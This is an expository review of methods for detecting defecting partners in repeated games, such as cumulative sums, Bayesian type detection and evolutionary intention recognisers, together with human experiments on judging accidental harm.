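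An allowance has to suit the game, and 0.5 per step would be far too large in Coins. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's version, a coin appears with a probability of 10% at each step when the board is empty, and half the coins are red, so Blue's debits would average less than 0.05 per step even if it took every red coin. The best allowance for detecting such a thief would be about 0.025. A bias of 0.05 per step would be as large as the thief's average debit, so no threshold or allowance could reliably tell a cooperator with that bias from a thief without it.

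Log-likelihood ratios avoid some of this difficulty. When no red coin is within reach, cooperators and thieves act alike, so the score for that step is zero. A partner's total falls only when it passes up a chance to steal, whereas a fixed allowance lowers the total at every step, even when the partner had no chance to defect.

### Choosing a threshold

In the third case, each extra point on the threshold adds two steps of delay but multiplies the time between false alarms by about 2.7. How high to set the threshold depends on how harmful a delay is compared with a false alarm. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay choose the settings of a factory's control chart by minimising the expected cost together with the delay, and an agent can do a simpler version of this calculation.

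Let a false alarm cost the agent $F$ points, let each step of undetected defection cost $c$, and let $\lambda$ be the chance per step that a cooperator starts defecting. With the scores and allowance of the third case, the average cost per step is approximately

$$\frac{F}{2e^{H}}+2\lambda cH,$$

leaving out a constant. This is lowest at $H=\log\left(F/4\lambda c\right)$. If a false alarm costs 20 points, undetected defection costs 2 per step, and one cooperator in a thousand starts defecting at each step, the best threshold is about 7.8. The agent then raises a false alarm about once in 5,000 steps and takes about 14 steps to detect a defector. If false alarms were ten times as costly, the threshold would rise by only 2.3 and detection would take about five steps longer.

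### Partners that change policy

*Towards a Fast Detection of Opponents in Repeated Stochastic Games* (Hernandez-Leal and Kaisers, 2017) tests how quickly an agent can recognise a new partner. The agent, Bayes-Pepper, first learns a policy for each known type of partner. It then plays a series of games without being told who its partner is. After each game, it updates its belief about the partner's type by applying Bayes' rule to the total reward. It also updates this belief during the game by comparing the states and actions it sees with those it would expect from each type, so it can switch policy before the game ends. It relies mostly on its earlier belief at the start of a game and gives more weight to new evidence as the game goes on.

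In the test game, the agent can walk to a goal worth 5 points or one worth 17, and loses points for each move and for collisions. A "defecting" partner usually blocks the way to the larger goal, while a "cooperative" one wanders off without paying attention to the agent. The best policy earns 3 points against the first and 14 against the second. The partner was replaced at random every 5 to 10 games, over 150 games, and the average rewards per game were:

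| Agent | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Told the partner's type | 8.48 |
| Bayes-Pepper | 5.44 |
| One fixed policy, learned against both types | 3.02 |
| Pepper, which learns during play | 2.33 |

Bayes-Pepper achieved about 44% of the improvement over the fixed policy that knowing the partner's type would have given. Its shortfall of 3 points per game adds up to about 23 points over an average partner's stay, roughly equivalent to settling for the small goal in two games when the large one was available. When the partner never changed, the shortfall was only 1.2 points per game with the cooperative type and 0.15 with the defecting type, so most of the 3-point shortfall came from having to detect changes. The test provides little evidence about recognising exploitation, because the two types differ in how they move and have no rewards to gain by cheating.

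An agent can also detect a change without a list of partner types. *Detecting Switches Against Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2017) describes DriftER, an algorithm that learns a model of its partner and tracks how often the model's predictions fail. It calculates a confidence interval for the error rate, and if the upper end rises for $n$ steps in a row, it flags a change in the partner and learns a new model. The value of $n$ is proportional to $\log\delta/\log\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest chance that the partner makes a mistake or experiments at any step, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error.

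The reasoning is that a run of $n$ independent mistakes has a probability of at most $\varepsilon^n$. If $\varepsilon$ is 10%, three in a row have a probability of at most 0.1%. But the agent checks at every step, so a partner that makes mistakes 10% of the time will produce such a run about once every 1,100 steps. The rule also doesn't count failures that are not consecutive, whereas a cumulative sum would. If half of the predictions fail after a change, a run of three takes 14 steps on average, and a run of six takes 126.

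An agent can detect some changes in its partner's strategy only by experimenting. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always defects can't tell when a partner switches from unconditional defection to tit-for-tat, since either way the partner defects in every round. DriftER therefore keeps trying actions that are inferior according to its current model. An amTFT agent can also detect such changes because it returns to cooperation after each punishment. A longer paper, *Efficiently detecting switches against non-stationary opponents* (2017), reports that DriftER outperformed earlier algorithms in games including the prisoner's dilemma and in a simulated energy market.

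These methods assume that the partner changes for reasons unrelated to the agent. In *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents*, Yang, Hao and colleagues (2018) consider partners that infer the agent's policy and choose the best reply to it. Their agent estimates what the partner believes about it, uses this to predict the partner's next policy, and relies less on the prediction when its own results get worse. If its average result over recent games falls below a threshold, it concludes that the partner's policy is new. Averaging over more games makes this conclusion more accurate but delays it. The method outperformed earlier ones, but only in competitive games, where the partner's reward is the opposite of the agent's, so the agent can work it out.

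### Staying under the threshold

A partner that knows how the detector works can defect just rarely enough to avoid detection. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma example for reciprocal Q-augmentation, each defection adds 2.85 to the total and each cooperation subtracts 0.15, so nineteen rounds of cooperation cancel one defection. If the threshold is above 2.85, a partner can defect in every twentieth round forever without being detected.

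With an allowance, only defection that adds more than the allowance per step pushes the total up in the long run. Noise makes it risky for a partner to go right up to that limit, however. In the third case, with an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 10, the Brownian approximation gives:

| Average added by the partner per step | Steps until the alarm | Total added by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 |
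| 0.5 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 620 | 186 |
| 0.1 | 9,300 | 930 |

A patient defector gains less per step but far more in total before the agent responds. In a 500-step game, a partner that adds 0.3 per step will often reach the end without triggering the alarm.

Log-likelihood ratios have the same weakness if the agent considers only full cooperation and full defection. Suppose a cooperator takes a red coin within its reach 2% of the time, by accident, and a selfish player does so 90% of the time. Taking the coin then adds 3.8 to the partner's running total, and leaving it subtracts 2.3. A partner that takes every third coin ends each cycle of three with a lower total than it started with, or back at zero, and never crosses a threshold above 3.8.

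The agent can run a second cumulative sum to detect partners that steal a third of the time. With a threshold of 10, it would detect such a partner after about 15 coins, but it would still miss a partner that steals one coin in ten. Wang and Xie describe running several sums in parallel, and another method that uses more memory and computation to search for whichever kind of defection best explains the recent data.

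Neither method can quickly detect a partner that defects only rarely. Even a sum designed for the purpose would need about 600 coins, at the same threshold, to distinguish between a partner that steals 5% of the coins and one that takes 2% by accident. The agent therefore has to decide what rate of defection is worth detecting, and a partner that knows this rate can safely stay below it. Keeping the threshold secret or varying it at random makes the rate harder to work out, but a partner that defects rarely enough can stay below it without knowing exactly what it is.

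## Does recognising intentions pay in evolving populations?

An agent that can tell cooperators from defectors won't necessarily score higher than a simpler one. Recognition takes effort, early mistakes lose points, and a crude rule such as tit-for-tat may do nearly as well. Biologists and computer scientists study this question with *evolutionary game theory*, in which many strategies compete in one population and the successful ones spread. Players that infer their partner's intentions usually do well in these models, but the results depend heavily on which rival strategies the researchers include.

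### How the models work

A typical model has 100 players, each with a fixed strategy. They all play each other, and a player's average payoff is its *fitness*. From time to time, a random player $i$ compares itself with another random player $j$ and copies $j$'s strategy with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(f_j-f_i)}},$$

where $f$ is fitness and $\beta$ is the strength of selection. If $j$ earns 1 point more than $i$, the probability is 52% when $\beta=0.1$ and 73% when $\beta=1$. Copying can represent either learning from others or successful individuals having more offspring.

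Copying alone would eventually leave a single strategy, so players also switch to a random strategy now and then (a *mutation*). If mutations are rare, each new strategy either dies out or takes over before the next one appears. For a mutant that always earns $\Delta$ more than the other $N-1$ players, the chance of taking over is

$$\rho=\frac{1-e^{-\beta\Delta}}{1-e^{-N\beta\Delta}}.$$

In a population of $N=100$, a mutant with no advantage has a 1% chance of taking over. If cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 point, a defector among unconditional cooperators earns about 1 point more per round than they do, and its chance of taking over is about 9.5% when the selection strength $\beta$ is 0.1.

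Researchers calculate these chances for every pair of strategies, then work out what share of the time the population spends with each one. The population may never settle on one strategy. For example, tit-for-tat players may replace defectors, but unconditional cooperators can then spread by luck, because they do just as well as tit-for-tat players when nobody defects. Once there are enough unconditional cooperators, defectors can invade.

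### Inferring intentions from both players' records

*Intention Recognition Promotes The Emergence of Cooperation* (Han, Pereira and Santos, 2011) adds an intention recogniser to such a population. The recogniser uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of what influences what, with probabilities attached. Here, the partner's trust in the recogniser affects the partner's intention, which affects the partner's moves.

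The recogniser remembers the last $M$ rounds. Let $n_{\text{own}}$ be the number of times it cooperated in those rounds minus the number of times it defected, and let $n_{\text{partner}}$ be the same for its partner. The network assumes that

$$P(\text{trust})=\frac12+\frac{n_{\text{own}}}{2M},\qquad P(\text{moves}\mid\text{cooperative})=\frac12+\frac{n_{\text{partner}}}{2M}.$$

A partner that trusts the recogniser intends to cooperate with probability $h$, and one that doesn't trust it does so with probability $1-h$. Applying Bayes' rule and simplifying, the recogniser cooperates if

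$$(2h-1)\,n_{\text{own}}+n_{\text{partner}}\ge 0.$$

With $M=2$ and $h=0.6$, this becomes a simple rule after the opening rounds. The recogniser cooperates if its partner cooperated in both of the last two rounds and defects if its partner defected in both. If the partner did one of each, the recogniser cooperates unless it has itself defected twice in a row. One accidental defection between two established recognisers therefore provokes no retaliation, whereas tit-for-tat players would begin to retaliate in turn and win-stay, lose-shift players would both defect for a round.

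Han and colleagues used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs a player $c$ and gives its partner $b$. Games lasted ten rounds on average. Each population contained unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and one other strategy. The percentage of time that the population spent with that other strategy was:

| Setting | Recogniser | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |
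|---|---|---|---|
| 1% action errors, $b/c=2$, $\beta=0.1$ | 68% | 54% | 4% |
| 10% action errors, $b/c=3$, $\beta=1$ | 91% | 10% | 0% |

The first setting is hard for win-stay, lose-shift. It cooperates with a defector every other round, so the defector earns $b/2$ per round on average. At $b/c=2$, that is as much as a win-stay, lose-shift player earns against another player using the same strategy. Win-stay, lose-shift also needs tit-for-tat players to drive out defectors first. When all five strategies competed in one population, win-stay, lose-shift did well, but the recogniser still did best.

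These results don't separate the value of recognising intentions from the value of remembering two rounds instead of one. A player could follow the $M=2$ rule without any concept of intention, and no rival strategy remembered two rounds. None was designed to exploit the recogniser's leniency either. A partner that defects in every other round always has a balanced record, so the recogniser keeps cooperating. With $b=2$ and $c=1$, this partner earns 1.5 points per round from a recogniser, while two recognisers earn 1 each, so it could invade a population of recognisers.

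Remembering six or ten rounds made the recogniser more accurate with both cooperators and defectors. But longer memories also slow its response to change. Suppose $M=10$ and both players have cooperated for ten rounds. If the partner then starts to always defect, the recogniser keeps cooperating for seven more rounds at $h=0.6$ and ten more at $h=0.9$. This delay hardly hurts the recogniser in the models because games are short and none of its rivals switches from cooperation to exploitation partway through.

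Han and colleagues suggest that $h$ should start low and rise during a game. A high value gives the recogniser's own record more weight, which helps it forgive mistakes after a good start. But after a bad start, its own defections lead it to expect more defection, so it takes longer to recognise a cooperator.

### Learning strategies from recorded play

A second recogniser identifies which known strategy its partner is using. Han, Pereira and Santos (2012), in *Corpus-based Intention Recognition in Cooperation Dilemmas*, recorded four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift. Each strategy played 20 times against every possible sequence of moves in games of 5 to 10 rounds, with 5% of moves going wrong. This produced 40,320 recordings per strategy.

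The recogniser describes each of its partner's moves together with the result of the previous round, such as "defected after both cooperated". It counts how often each description $A$ occurs in the recordings of each strategy $I$, then chooses the strategy that maximises

$$P(I)\prod_j P(A_j\mid I).$$

It also learns from the same recordings which move earns the most against each strategy. It defects against both unconditional strategies and cooperates with tit-for-tat. It cooperates with win-stay, lose-shift only if both players made the same move in the last round.

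In new games with the same noise, the recogniser identified unconditional defectors correctly 99.9% of the time. It was much worse at telling the more cooperative strategies apart, correctly identifying unconditional cooperators 86% of the time, tit-for-tat players 82% and win-stay, lose-shift players 58%.

After two rounds of mutual cooperation, the recogniser classes its partner as an unconditional cooperator and defects. Those rounds shouldn't help it tell the three strategies apart, because all of them would cooperate again, but the frequencies also reflect how often each situation came up in the recordings, and mutual cooperation was most common with unconditional cooperators. The defection is a useful test, because tit-for-tat retaliates and an unconditional cooperator doesn't. Without noise, the recogniser goes back to cooperating with tit-for-tat from the fifth round. Two recognisers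 test each other at the same time and lose only one round of cooperation.

With $b=3$ and $c=1$, two recognisers score 18 points each over ten rounds, compared with 20 each for two players that always cooperate. Against an unconditional cooperator, the recogniser scores 28 and its partner loses 4. This exploitation stops unconditional cooperators from spreading by chance and letting defectors back in. The recogniser's success is evidence that recognising a partner's strategy is an advantage, but part of the benefit comes from exploiting the most cooperative partners.

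In simulations with unconditional cooperators and defectors, the recogniser always took over the population once $b/c$ reached about 1.4. Tit-for-tat needed about 2.1, and win-stay, lose-shift never won at ratios up to 2.4. In a population with all five strategies and $b/c=3$, the recogniser did best when 1% of moves went wrong. At 5%, it did best only when selection was weak. Win-stay, lose-shift won when selection was strong, even though the recogniser had learned from recordings with the same error rate.

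### How much can recognition cost?

To represent the effort of recognition, Han and colleagues subtracted a fixed cost $\varsigma$ from the recogniser's payoff in each round. If there are only unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and recognisers, no moves go wrong and games last $m$ rounds, natural selection favours a recogniser over a population of defectors when

$$\varsigma<\frac{b-c}{3}-\frac{2b+c}{3m}.$$

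With $b=3$, $c=1$ and $m=10$, the limit is about 0.43 points per round, or 43% of the cost of cooperating.

The recogniser can withstand only a much smaller payoff penalty for recognising intentions when simpler reciprocal strategies are also present. In the population of five strategies, win-stay, lose-shift replaced the recogniser within the range of penalties tested, which went up to 0.1. Cooperation survived because win-stay, lose-shift players also cooperate with each other. Han and colleagues don't estimate how large the penalty would really be. For an artificial agent, looking up a few frequencies takes very little computation, but simulating hundreds of possible futures after every step may not be worthwhile if a rule that needs less computation does almost as well.

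### Asking for a commitment when unsure

A player that can't tell what its partner intends could ask for a binding commitment. *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas* (Han, Santos and colleagues, 2015) studies this in a prisoner's dilemma that each pair plays only once. A player can pay to arrange a commitment, and a partner that accepts it and then defects has to pay compensation. If the partner refuses, the proposer doesn't play.

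Suppose $b=4$, $c=1$, arranging a commitment costs 2 and compensation is 4. A player that always proposes a commitment gets these results:

| Partner | Proposer's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Another proposer (each pays half the time) | 2 | 2 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 1 | 3 |
| Free-rider: cooperates only if someone else arranges a commitment | 1 | 3 |
| Fake committer: accepts, then defects | 1 | 0 |
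| Unconditional defector: refuses | 0 | 0 |

The compensation deters fake committers. But a free-rider earns 3 points from a proposer, more than the 2 that proposers earn from each other, so free-riders can take over a population of proposers.

An agent using the combined strategy first predicts its partner's intention. If its confidence in the prediction is above a threshold, it cooperates when it expects cooperation and defects when it expects defection. Otherwise it proposes a commitment. An intermediate threshold works best, because the agent acts on bad predictions if the threshold is too low and gives up payoff to arrange unnecessary commitments if it is too high.

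In the basic model, confidence is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and a prediction made with 70% confidence is correct 70% of the time. If the player acts only when its confidence exceeds 0.28, the threshold Han and colleagues use in one example, it acts on 72% of its predictions, and 64% of those are correct. Even such poor predictions help the player resist free-riders. But when arranging a commitment costs 3 instead of 2, the population spends 48% of its time with free-riders and 17% with the combined strategy.

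Better predictions reduce the need for commitments. With $b=2$ and $c=1$, a player whose accuracy varied between 90% and 100% could rely on predictions alone, even when a well-enforced commitment cost only 0.25. When a commitment cost 1 and the compensation was lower, accuracy that varied between 60% and 100% was enough.

The model measures the value of a prediction with a given accuracy, but doesn't specify how the player makes it. Other detectors could supply the prediction. An agent that calculates the probability that its partner will cooperate could act on that estimate when it is close to 0 or 1, and propose a commitment when it is near one half.

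### Bayesian tit-for-tat

*Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty) studies a player that copies its partner's estimated strategy. The player updates its estimate after every round and uses the most probable values, without working out which move would earn the most. If its partner seems to cooperate 80% of the time after cooperation and 30% after defection, the player does the same.

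The game has a rich state, where paying 1 point gives the partner 10, and a poor state, where it gives the partner 2. Any defection in the rich state moves the players to the poor one. The researchers compared three rules for returning, and tested Bayesian tit-for-tat against 16 fixed strategies whose responses in each state are always the same:

| When the players return to the rich state | Fixed strategies it outcompetes |
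|---|---|
| Only if both cooperate | 10 of 16 |
| If at least one cooperates | 8 of 16 |
| Whatever they do | 9 of 16 |

Bayesian tit-for-tat did best against strategies that rarely return cooperation in the rich state. It could not keep out unconditional cooperators, because two Bayesian players sometimes defect against each other and unconditional cooperators never do. Once unconditional cooperators enter the population, defectors can invade too.

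One reason for the mutual defections may be that the player learns slowly. It has to estimate four probabilities in a game that lasts about ten rounds on average. Its update also uses the probability that it cooperated in the last round, even though it knows which move it made. If that probability was 50%, it expects a tit-for-tat partner to cooperate half the time, just like a partner that tosses a coin. If it used its actual move, it could start telling the two partners apart after one round.

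When a population started with only defectors, adding Bayesian tit-for-tat greatly increased cooperation under two of the return rules. Under the rule that one cooperator is enough to restore the rich state, the increase was small unless half the mutants were Bayesian players. But the researchers left out every fixed strategy that plays tit-for-tat or always cooperates in the rich state. The remaining eight all defect in the rich state after their partner cooperates, so none could sustain cooperation there. The experiment therefore shows that Bayesian tit-for-tat can establish cooperation among selfish rivals, but not that it works better than ordinary tit-for-tat.

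A player doesn't have to match its estimate of its partner's cooperativeness exactly. In *Inferring to C or not to C*, Patra, Sengupta and colleagues (2024) tested variants in a single-state game. A player slightly less cooperative than its estimate outperformed a larger set of fixed strategies, while a more generous one did better when cooperation was very valuable.

### When mistaken reasoning survives

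More accurate reasoning about a partner can make both players worse off. In the *centipede game*, two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a sum, which ends the game, or pass, which makes the sum grow. Suppose the shares start at 4 and 1 and double with each pass. The player with the last turn will take the larger share, so the player before them should take it first, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn. If both players reason this way, the first player takes the larger share immediately, and they earn only 4 and 1.

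If the first player passes and the partner takes the larger share, the first player gets 2 instead of 4. If the partner passes too, the first player can take 16. So passing is worthwhile if the partner has more than a one in seven chance of passing. If players sometimes make mistakes in their reasoning, that chance may be high enough.

Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of a Theory of Mind*, let strategies with different depths of reasoning compete in this game. Players who reasoned only a limited number of steps ahead survived natural selection if they could make reasoning errors and later gains were tempting enough. An optimism bias evolved alongside the errors. A follow-up, *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (2025), studies players who systematically expect higher but uncertain gains. Selection depends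 on payoffs rather than on accurate beliefs, so a player that overestimates its partner's willingness to continue can do better than one that predicts it correctly.

### Labelled moves

Most of these models label every move in advance as cooperation or defection. The recognisers infer a partner's next move or overall strategy, but they never have to decide whether a step across a board was cooperative. Qi and Vul argue that the games usually studied in game theory are too simple to require reasoning about other minds, and that the advantage of such reasoning becomes clear when the game keeps changing. The Bayesian Reciprocator is an exception among evolutionary models because it could handle games without labelled moves. It outcompeted simpler strategies in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*.

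The errors in these models are also easier to handle than errors in classifying behaviour. Accidental moves are independent, so a recogniser can average them out over several rounds. The $M=2$ recogniser would also cope well with independent mistakes in reading its partner's moves. If it misread 10% of a cooperator's moves as defections, it would see two defections in a row only about once every 110 rounds.

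In a game like Coins, however, an agent may misread the same harmless habit again and again, as Grim did when it treated unfamiliar movements as defections. If it misread 60% of a cooperator's rounds as defections, it would see two defections in a row after four or five rounds on average. Remembering more rounds wouldn't correct the error, because the habit would show up in those rounds too.

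## How do people judge ambiguous acts?

People often have to decide whether someone who harmed them meant to. In the grid games of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, observers could judge whether a player was cooperating from a step or two, because the players chose those steps deliberately. In daily life, accidents can make the result of an act differ from what the person intended. To find out whether people respond to the intention or the result, experimental economists add chance to simple money games. One player makes a choice, a die or coin helps determine the result, and a second player responds.

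### A fair choice with a selfish result

In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game*, Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009) had one player choose one of three dice and roll it to divide $10 with another player. The selfish die gives the roller all $10 on a roll of 1 to 4, splits the money equally on a 5, and gives everything to the other player on a 6. The fair die usually splits the money equally and the generous die usually gives everything to the other player, but any die can produce any of the three results. The choice of die therefore shows what the roller wants, regardless of the result.

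The other player, the responder, could add up to $9 to the roller's payoff or take up to $9 away, at no cost. Responders decided in advance what they would do for each of the nine combinations of die and result. The experimenters carried out this decision in only one game in ten, and both players knew it, so a roller had little reason to choose the fair die to avoid punishment. In one of two comparison games, the roller had to use a die with equal chances of all three results. In the other, the first player chose the split directly. Thirty pairs played each of the three games, 180 people in all.

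Of the 30 responders in the main game, 11 responded only to the result, 14 responded to both the result and the choice of die, and none responded to the choice alone. The other five gave the roller $9 whatever happened. On average, a selfish result lowered the response by $4.29 compared with a fair result, and choosing the selfish die lowered it by $1.47 compared with the fair die. Responders were therefore harsher to someone who chose the fair die and rolled a selfish result than to someone who chose the selfish die and rolled an equal split.

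The comparison games let Cushman and colleagues divide the response into three parts:

| Part of the response | Selfish instead of fair | Generous instead of fair |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the choice of die | −$1.47 | No clear effect |
| Response to the result when the roller had no choice of die | −$2.17 | +$2.53 |
| Extra response to the result when the roller chose the die | −$2.12 | No clear effect |
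| Total response when the first player chose the split | −$5.77 | +$2.33 |

The three parts for selfish results add up to $5.76, almost exactly the total in the last row. This close agreement is partly luck, because the observed figure has a standard error of about $1.12.

Once the responder knows which die the roller chose, the roll gives no further information about the roller's intention. The selfish die produces a selfish split four times in six whoever rolls it, so someone who judged intentions by Bayes' rule would ignore the result. About half of the $4.29 isn't blame, since responders made a similar adjustment when the roller had no choice, probably to even out the money. The other half appeared only when the roller had chosen the die. Cushman and colleagues call this a *control* effect, meaning that people hold someone responsible for a bad result they had some control over, even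 if they didn't intend it.

### Good intentions and bad luck at work

*The Road to Hell* (Charness and Levine, 2004) found that people responded more to intentions than to results. In the experiment, 244 students played as firms or workers. A firm with $12 chose a wage of $4 or $8, and a coin toss then raised or lowered the worker's pay by $2 without affecting the firm. The worker could then leave the firm's money alone, or give up $1 to raise or lower it by $4.

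A worker could therefore end up with $6 in two ways, through a low wage and good luck or through a high wage and bad luck. But a firm that paid the high wage had less money left, so workers might have rewarded it out of sympathy. In a second version, the firm started with $14 and the coin moved $2 between the firm and the worker. The firm then had $8 whichever way the worker came to have $6. Workers with $6 responded as follows:

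| Version | Wage and luck | Punished the firm | Rewarded the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin affects only the worker | Low wage, good luck | 19% | 10% |
| Coin affects only the worker | High wage, bad luck | 3% | 39% |
| Coin affects both | Low wage, good luck | 40% | 2.5% |
| Coin affects both | High wage, bad luck | 9% | 14% |

In the second version, both players had the same amounts of money in the two cases, so the difference must be due to how they got those amounts. The samples are small, though, and the last row is based on only 22 decisions. Luck also affected how often workers rewarded a high wage in this version. They did so 58% of the time when the coin had favoured them at the firm's expense, but only 14% when it had favoured the firm. Luck made almost no difference to how often they punished a low wage. The published article, *Intention and Stochastic Outcomes* (2007), likewise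 reports a strong response to intentions and a more modest one to results.

The wage and dice experiments disagree less than they appear to, because the relative effect of intentions and luck on the money differed between them. In the wage game, the firm's choice and the coin toss each changed the worker's pay by $4. In the dice game, a selfish result cost the responder $5 compared with a fair one, but choosing the selfish die lowered the responder's expected payoff by only $2.50, if the fair die has the same kind of odds as the selfish die. Responders took away $1.47 for the choice and $4.29 for the result, but the gap is much smaller per dollar of expected or actual loss, at about 59 cents and 86 cents. Workers also had to pay to punish, while punishment was free in the dice game, which may have encouraged responders to even out the money.

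### What else could the person have done?

An act reveals little about someone's intentions if they had no alternative. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008), in *Testing theories of fairness*, compared moves that a person chose with identical moves determined by dice. In their game, two players start with 12 points each. The first can take up to 6 points from the second or give up to 6, which the experimenter triples. The second can then reward the first with up to 18 points, or spend points on punishment, with each point spent removing 3 from the first player.

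In 33 pairs, the first player chose their own move. In another 23 pairs, an experimenter rolled dice in front of the second player to determine the first player's move. The odds of each move matched how often people had made it in an earlier experiment. Second players in both groups saw these frequencies, so they had no reason to think the dice were less fair than a typical person.

| First player's move | Average effect of the response, if a person chose | If dice chose |
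|---|---|---|
| Takes 6 points | −8.1 | −1.4 |
| Gives 6 points | +6.6 | +1.4 |

When dice determined the move, 30% of second players neither rewarded nor punished anything, compared with none when a person chose it. These effects are strong, but the experiment can't separate intention from control, because using dice removed both. In Cushman and colleagues' dice game, intention accounted for only about 41% ($1.47 out of $3.59) of the extra response to a selfish split that someone had chosen.

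Even when every move is deliberate, people judge a move partly by the alternatives the player had. Falk and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs with small *ultimatum games*, in which one player proposes a division of money and the other accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. The proposer could either offer 8–2, keeping 8 points and giving the responder 2, or choose one other division. Rejecting 8–2 always meant giving up 2 points, but responders rejected it 44% of the time when the alternative was 5–5 and only 9% of the time when it was 10–0.

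Bayesian inference explains why the same offer can support different conclusions about the proposer, depending on the alternative. Suppose a selfish proposer would choose 8–2 over 5–5 90% of the time and a fair-minded one 20% of the time. If both types are equally likely beforehand, the offer implies an 82% chance that the proposer is selfish. If the alternative is 10–0, a selfish proposer might choose 8–2 only 20% of the time and a fair-minded one 90% of the time, so the same offer implies only an 18% chance. Falk and colleagues suggest that this is why politicians and business leaders so often say there is no alternative when they make unpopular decisions.

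The same reasoning applies to trust. Suppose one player can end a game with 20 points each, or let a second player choose between 25 points each and a split of 15 for the first player and 30 for the second. Passing up the safe 20 shows trust, which the second player may want to repay. Handing over the decision doesn't show trust if the first player had no safe option. In *Positive reciprocity and intentions in trust games*, McCabe, Rigdon and Smith (2003) tested this idea with simple two-person games. Their results contradicted theories in which only payoffs matter, but fitted a theory in which people repay trust.

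### Accidents in repeated games

In the games so far, the players did not meet again. In a repeated game, a partner's intention also helps to predict what the partner will do next. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas under three conditions. In two of them, each move had a one in eight chance of turning into its opposite. Players in one of these conditions saw both the move their partner had intended and the move that took effect, while players in the other saw only the move that took effect. The third condition had no errors.

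The comparison covers 338 people in a Harvard laboratory. Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner either 3 or 8. After some practice, players cooperated in the following share of rounds:

| Benefit to the partner | Intentions shown | No errors | Intentions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 60% | 49% | 32% |
| 8 points | 75% | 78% | 59% |

Showing intentions brought cooperation to at least roughly the level that people reached without errors. When a partner's intended and actual moves differed, the player's next move matched the intention 82% of the time. By Rand and colleagues' estimates, 77% of players used strategies that ignored results when the benefit was small, and 69% did so when it was large. (The groups with hidden intentions came from earlier sessions, so some of the difference in cooperation could come from the change of participants.)

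Some players did respond to results, and how they responded depended on the benefit of cooperation. When the benefit was small, about 15% were *punitive*, treating an accidental defection as if it were deliberate. When it was large, about 19% were *tolerant*, forgiving a partner who had tried to defect but cooperated by accident. Rand and colleagues suggest that a lucky accident gives players a chance to restart cooperation, which is more attractive when cooperation is worth more. Neither habit reduced these players' payoffs much, so they had little reason to drop it. Players showed no sign of learning to ignore results as they gained experience.

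The wording used to describe an accident also affects how deliberate it seems. In a follow-up with 96 people online, Rand and colleagues described the same random mechanism either as an error that changed a player's move or as a choice between two lotteries. When a cooperative choice led to a bad result, participants rated how intentional the result was on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 2.27 with error wording and 3.33 with lottery wording. Choosing a die resembles choosing a lottery, which may be another reason responders in the dice game blamed people for bad luck.

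### Giving a partner the benefit of the doubt

When intentions are hidden, a player has to infer them from the moves that take effect. Suppose a partner either always intends to cooperate or always intends to defect, and the player starts with even odds. If each move has a one in eight chance of being flipped by error, each cooperative move multiplies the odds that the partner is a cooperator by seven, and each defection divides them by seven. After two cooperative moves, the odds are 49:1. A defection then lowers them to 7:1, so that defection was probably an accident. A second defection brings the odds back to even.

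Players often behaved as this calculation suggests. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) found that when noisy games offered enough benefit from cooperation, successful strategies were lenient, meaning they didn't retaliate for the first defection. FORRT's catalogue of replications records one successful replication of the study, which confirms the original effect but doesn't explain why people were lenient.

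Rand and colleagues' comparison helps to separate doubt about intentions from other reasons for leniency. When the benefit was large, players kept cooperating after a first defection 66% of the time if intentions were hidden, 55% if intentions were visible and the defection was deliberate, and 42% in games without errors. Some of the leniency therefore probably came from doubt, but players were lenient more than half the time even when they could see that the defection was deliberate. When the benefit was small, hiding intentions made no difference to leniency (29% compared with 28%).

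Players also kept track of more of the past when they couldn't see what their partner had intended than when they could. When intentions were hidden, only 43% of the cooperative strategies used at most one past round, compared with 74% to 81% in the other conditions.

Letting partners state their intentions is less effective than revealing their actual intentions. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017), players in noisy repeated games could announce their intended move, but nobody could check the announcement. Most messages were honest, although most players lied at least occasionally. The messages increased cooperation when cooperating was very valuable and reduced it when cooperating was less valuable.

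### How a relationship changes what an act implies

Players in these experiments were strangers, but people usually know something about each other. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) studied how a known relationship changes what people infer from an act. Their six preregistered experiments, with 1,554 participants, concerned how formal or intimate a relationship is. The experiments didn't cover hostility, so they can't show whether people judge a rival's accident more harshly than a friend's.

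The model extends inverse planning by adding a social cost to each joint action. If $I$ is the intimacy of a relationship, from 0 to 1, the discomfort of action $a$ is

$$\text{discomfort}(a\mid I)=\text{risk}(a)\,(1-I)^\gamma,$$

where $\text{risk}(a)$ is how much the action exposes the two people to each other and $\gamma$ determines how quickly intimacy reduces the discomfort. The total cost of an action is this discomfort plus the physical effort.

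For example, suppose two people can either bite from the same burrito, with a risk of 4, or fetch a knife, which takes an effort of 2 and carries no risk. With $\gamma=1$, sharing bites is a loss of 1 point for two close friends with $I=0.75$. This is less than the effort of fetching the knife, so they have no reason to fetch it. For two colleagues with $I=0.25$, the loss is 3 points. If they share the burrito anyway, an observer needs another explanation, such as that they were very hungry or that the nearest knife was far away.

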